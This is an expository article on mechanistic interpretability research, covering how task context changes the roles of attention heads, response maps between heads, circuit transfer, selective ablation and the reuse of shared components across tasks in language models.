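Ablation shows whether two tasks need a component, but not whether the component does the same thing in both. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) studies this by changing the task while keeping the information in the prompt the same.

The prompts describe three places with invented names, here called A, B and C, and state whether each of the connections A → B, B → C and A → C is present. One task asks whether A → B and B → C are both present, forming a path from A to C through B. Another asks whether the direct connection A → C is present. The facts and the answer format are the same in both tasks.

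In five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, Mohapatra and Bassett changed the output of selected heads by a fixed amount and measured the response in later parts of the model. The effects depended on the task. In the smallest model, the influence of the earliest selected head on the last one was 0.0107 in the path task and 0.0238 in the direct-connection task, in standardised units. The earliest head's influence on the middle one was −0.0145 in the path task and 0.0010 in the direct-connection task.

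The researchers then changed which question the model answered without changing the prompt. Each prompt now asked either "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same question about Fact 2. They added the average difference in activations between the two questions to the residual stream before layer 12. In both models tested, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, this edit made the model answer the other question on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Both models still answered correctly on all 512 prompts where the answers were the same. Random edits of the same size never changed an answer.

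The table shows the mean squared change in the outputs of two later heads when a fact changed from absent to present, measured before and after the edit. The written question was always about Fact 1.

| Head | Response to Fact 1 | Response to Fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 26 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, layer 32 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, layer 24 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
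| Qwen, layer 32 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

The heads switched almost completely from one fact to the other, so "the head that reads Fact 1" would misdescribe any of them. But most other heads in the late layers switched too. An earlier part of the model may select the relevant fact, and the later heads then process it. In that case, a head could perform the same operation on different inputs before and after the edit.

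Neither head caused much of the change in the answer. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored a single head's original output while leaving the edit in place, they reversed 0.6% to 1.6% of the edit's effect on the logits. The experiment shows how these heads' roles depend on the task, but it doesn't give a complete circuit for either question.

### Predicting how one head affects another

The next experiment tested whether the effect of the earlier head in each pair on the later one also depends on the task. Mohapatra and Bassett pushed the earlier head's output in two directions, indexed by $k$. They recorded the change in that head, $\mathbf{a}_k$, and the resulting change in the later head, $\mathbf{b}_k$. From these they built a response map:

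$$M = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{\mathbf{b}_k \mathbf{a}_k^\top}{\lVert \mathbf{a}_k \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the map $M$ by a new change in the earlier head's output gives a prediction of the later head's response. The researchers built one map before the task edit and another after it, using the same prompt. They then replaced the earlier head's output with its output from a prompt that differed in one fact, and predicted the later head's response.

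As a one-dimensional example with invented numbers, suppose a one-unit change in the earlier head raises the later head by 0.8 before the edit and by 0.2 after it. The average of the two maps predicts 0.5 and is wrong by 0.3 in both cases. A map that matches the current task avoids this error.

The matching map's mean squared error was 53.6% lower than the average map's in Gemma, but only 5.0% lower in Qwen. The difference between the models is clearer when the errors are expressed as a share of the error from predicting no response.

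| Prediction | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two maps | 39% | 85% |
| Map for the current task | 18% | 81% |

In Qwen, even the better map missed most of the response. This may be because the heads' interaction hardly depends on the task, or because a linear map built from two directions describes it poorly. The Gemma result is much stronger evidence that the task matters. But the researchers tested each map on the same prompt they built it from, so the result doesn't show that they could predict the heads' interaction on a new prompt.

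### Which task is the model doing?

When tasks share components, a circuit can fail to explain why the model is doing one task and not another. We can measure in bits how much a component narrows down the task. Suppose six tasks are equally likely, and we learn that a component is in the circuit for the current task. If $k$ of the six circuits contain it, $k$ tasks remain possible, so we have gained $\log_2(6/k)$ bits of information about the task.

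| Tasks that use the component | Information about the task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 bits |
| 2 | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 1 bit |
| 6 | 0 bits |

All six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B use the same 17 components, so knowing that a task uses one of them gives 0 bits of information about which task it is, however much damage removing that component causes. A component identifies a task only when no other task uses it.

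Components shared by only some tasks can still identify a task in combination. If one component serves addition, logic and the name task, and another serves addition and the two sets of science questions, only addition uses both. But identifying a task doesn't explain how the model does it. A component that appears only in addition problems gives 2.58 bits of information about which task the model is doing, even if we don't know how the component helps it add.

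A modular explanation largely avoids this loss because it specifies which operation differs. "Find the state, then its capital" and "find the state, then its governor" share their first operation but not their second. However, the explanation is correct only if the model actually performs these operations, even if they are a valid way to answer the question.

### One name for each component

Researchers often name a component after the task in which they found it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten sparse features most closely associated with each head in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. The estimate is rough because a person may miss what ten features have in common or see a pattern that isn't there.

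*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects to sorting heads into named types partly for this reason. It also argues that a list of separate types hides how heads relate to one another.

A modular explanation doesn't have this problem as long as it names operations without saying where in the model they happen. The problem returns when a researcher tries to locate an operation. The claim "This head performs the operation 'capital of'" again gives a component a single name, and it may be true only for certain prompts. A more careful claim would be that the head contributes to "capital of" when the model receives a question about capitals.

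### Predicting behaviour in a new context

A circuit found on one kind of prompt may not work on another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested this with two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to his enemy Scar. For each question, it selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. Across three models, the answer then began with the intermediate concept, such as "Simba", in 26 of 32 cases. The same neurons had a similar effect on rephrasings of the question, but a much weaker one on other two-step questions.

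Neurons can also transfer well to new questions because they have little to do with the content. In a second experiment, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital by 27% on the original questions and by 24% on ten new ones. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons were necessary in every case, but their signal was nearly constant, so it could not help predict which capital the model would name.

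A modular explanation works better if the model uses the same operation in the new context. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses this condition to predict whether a model's answer will be correct. One version of the method identifies the part of the activation that represents an intermediate variable, then changes the rest. If the variable still determines the answer as expected, the method treats the answer as more likely to be correct.

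This reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. Someone who knows that a model can find capitals still needs to know whether it will do so on a new prompt. Khandelwal and Pavlick showed that models can often answer both steps of a question correctly on their own but fail to combine them.

### Changing one behaviour alone

When abilities share components, removing an unwanted one can damage others. Li and Subramani's results make this likely for whole components, but in other experiments the damage varied a lot. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used the weights of GPT-2 XL's attention heads to find those that implement a named operation, then removed those heads. The table gives accuracy on the operation and on one control task, before and after the removal.

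| Operation | Heads removed | Operation | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 38 | 88% → 0% | 71% → 72% |
| Company to product | 73 | 40% → 8% | 40% → 41% |
| Copying names | 133 | 76% → 0% | 71% → 60% |
| Object to broader category | 99 | 71% → 32% | 71% → 41% |

Removing 38 random heads lowered accuracy on capitals only to 86%, so the first result is quite selective. In the last result, the control task lost almost as much accuracy as the target task, so the effect is not selective. Using only one control task is also a weak check on side effects.

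Removing smaller units can have more selective effects. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the features for one kind of fact about countries usually left accuracy on other questions at or near 100%, but removing the features for changing verb forms lowered accuracy on every task, in some cases to between 62% and 73%. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the neurons most important for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains, such as physical reasoning, by less than 0.5%. This selectivity between broad abilities would be useful for affecting language as a whole, but not for changing a single language task.

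A modular explanation describes what an ideal edit would change but does not guarantee that such an edit exists. In the program from the beginning, it would be better to change what one call passes to the shared `look_up` than to delete `look_up`. Similarly, Mohapatra and Bassett's task edit changed which fact the model read without damaging its ability to read facts, but that edit lasts for only one run. A permanent change to the weights that two operations share may still affect both. Li and Subramani make the same distinction when they say their findings apply less directly to edits of single directions.

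### Is reuse what we should expect?

Li and Subramani argue, against their own criterion, that low specificity is a defect only if each task should have its own circuit. A model that learned general operations, such as finding a relevant word and copying it, would use them in many tasks, just as a program can call `look_up` in two functions. This reuse could be why the model handles new tasks.

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied the heads behind contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. Searches on different relations returned different sets of heads, but these sets shared a core that worked across relations, with some variation between families of relations. In this case, looking only for heads unique to each relation would have missed the main mechanism.

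Circuits can share a component because the model reuses a general operation, much as two functions in a program can call the same `look_up`. But knowing that both functions call `look_up` doesn't tell a programmer why one of them returned "Austin", and identifying a shared component doesn't explain a particular prediction either. Sharing also isn't enough to show that an operation is general, since all six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B contain the head that mostly attends to the opening marker.

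The program also shows what a list of components lacks. The call `look_up(CAPITALS, "Texas")` says much more than the name `look_up`, because it includes the table and the key, and the rest of the program determines where the result goes. A useful account of a shared component needs the equivalent information:

- **Its input.** Researchers can patch in another fact or concept and see whether the component's output changes accordingly.
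- **The task state.** They can change the model's representation of the task while keeping the prompt fixed, as Mohapatra and Bassett did.
- **The connections in use.** They can cut every connection outside the proposed circuit, including the unused outputs of components inside it.

Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component. When Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only selected connections, the extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A list of the right components can therefore omit most of the connections that make them produce the answer.
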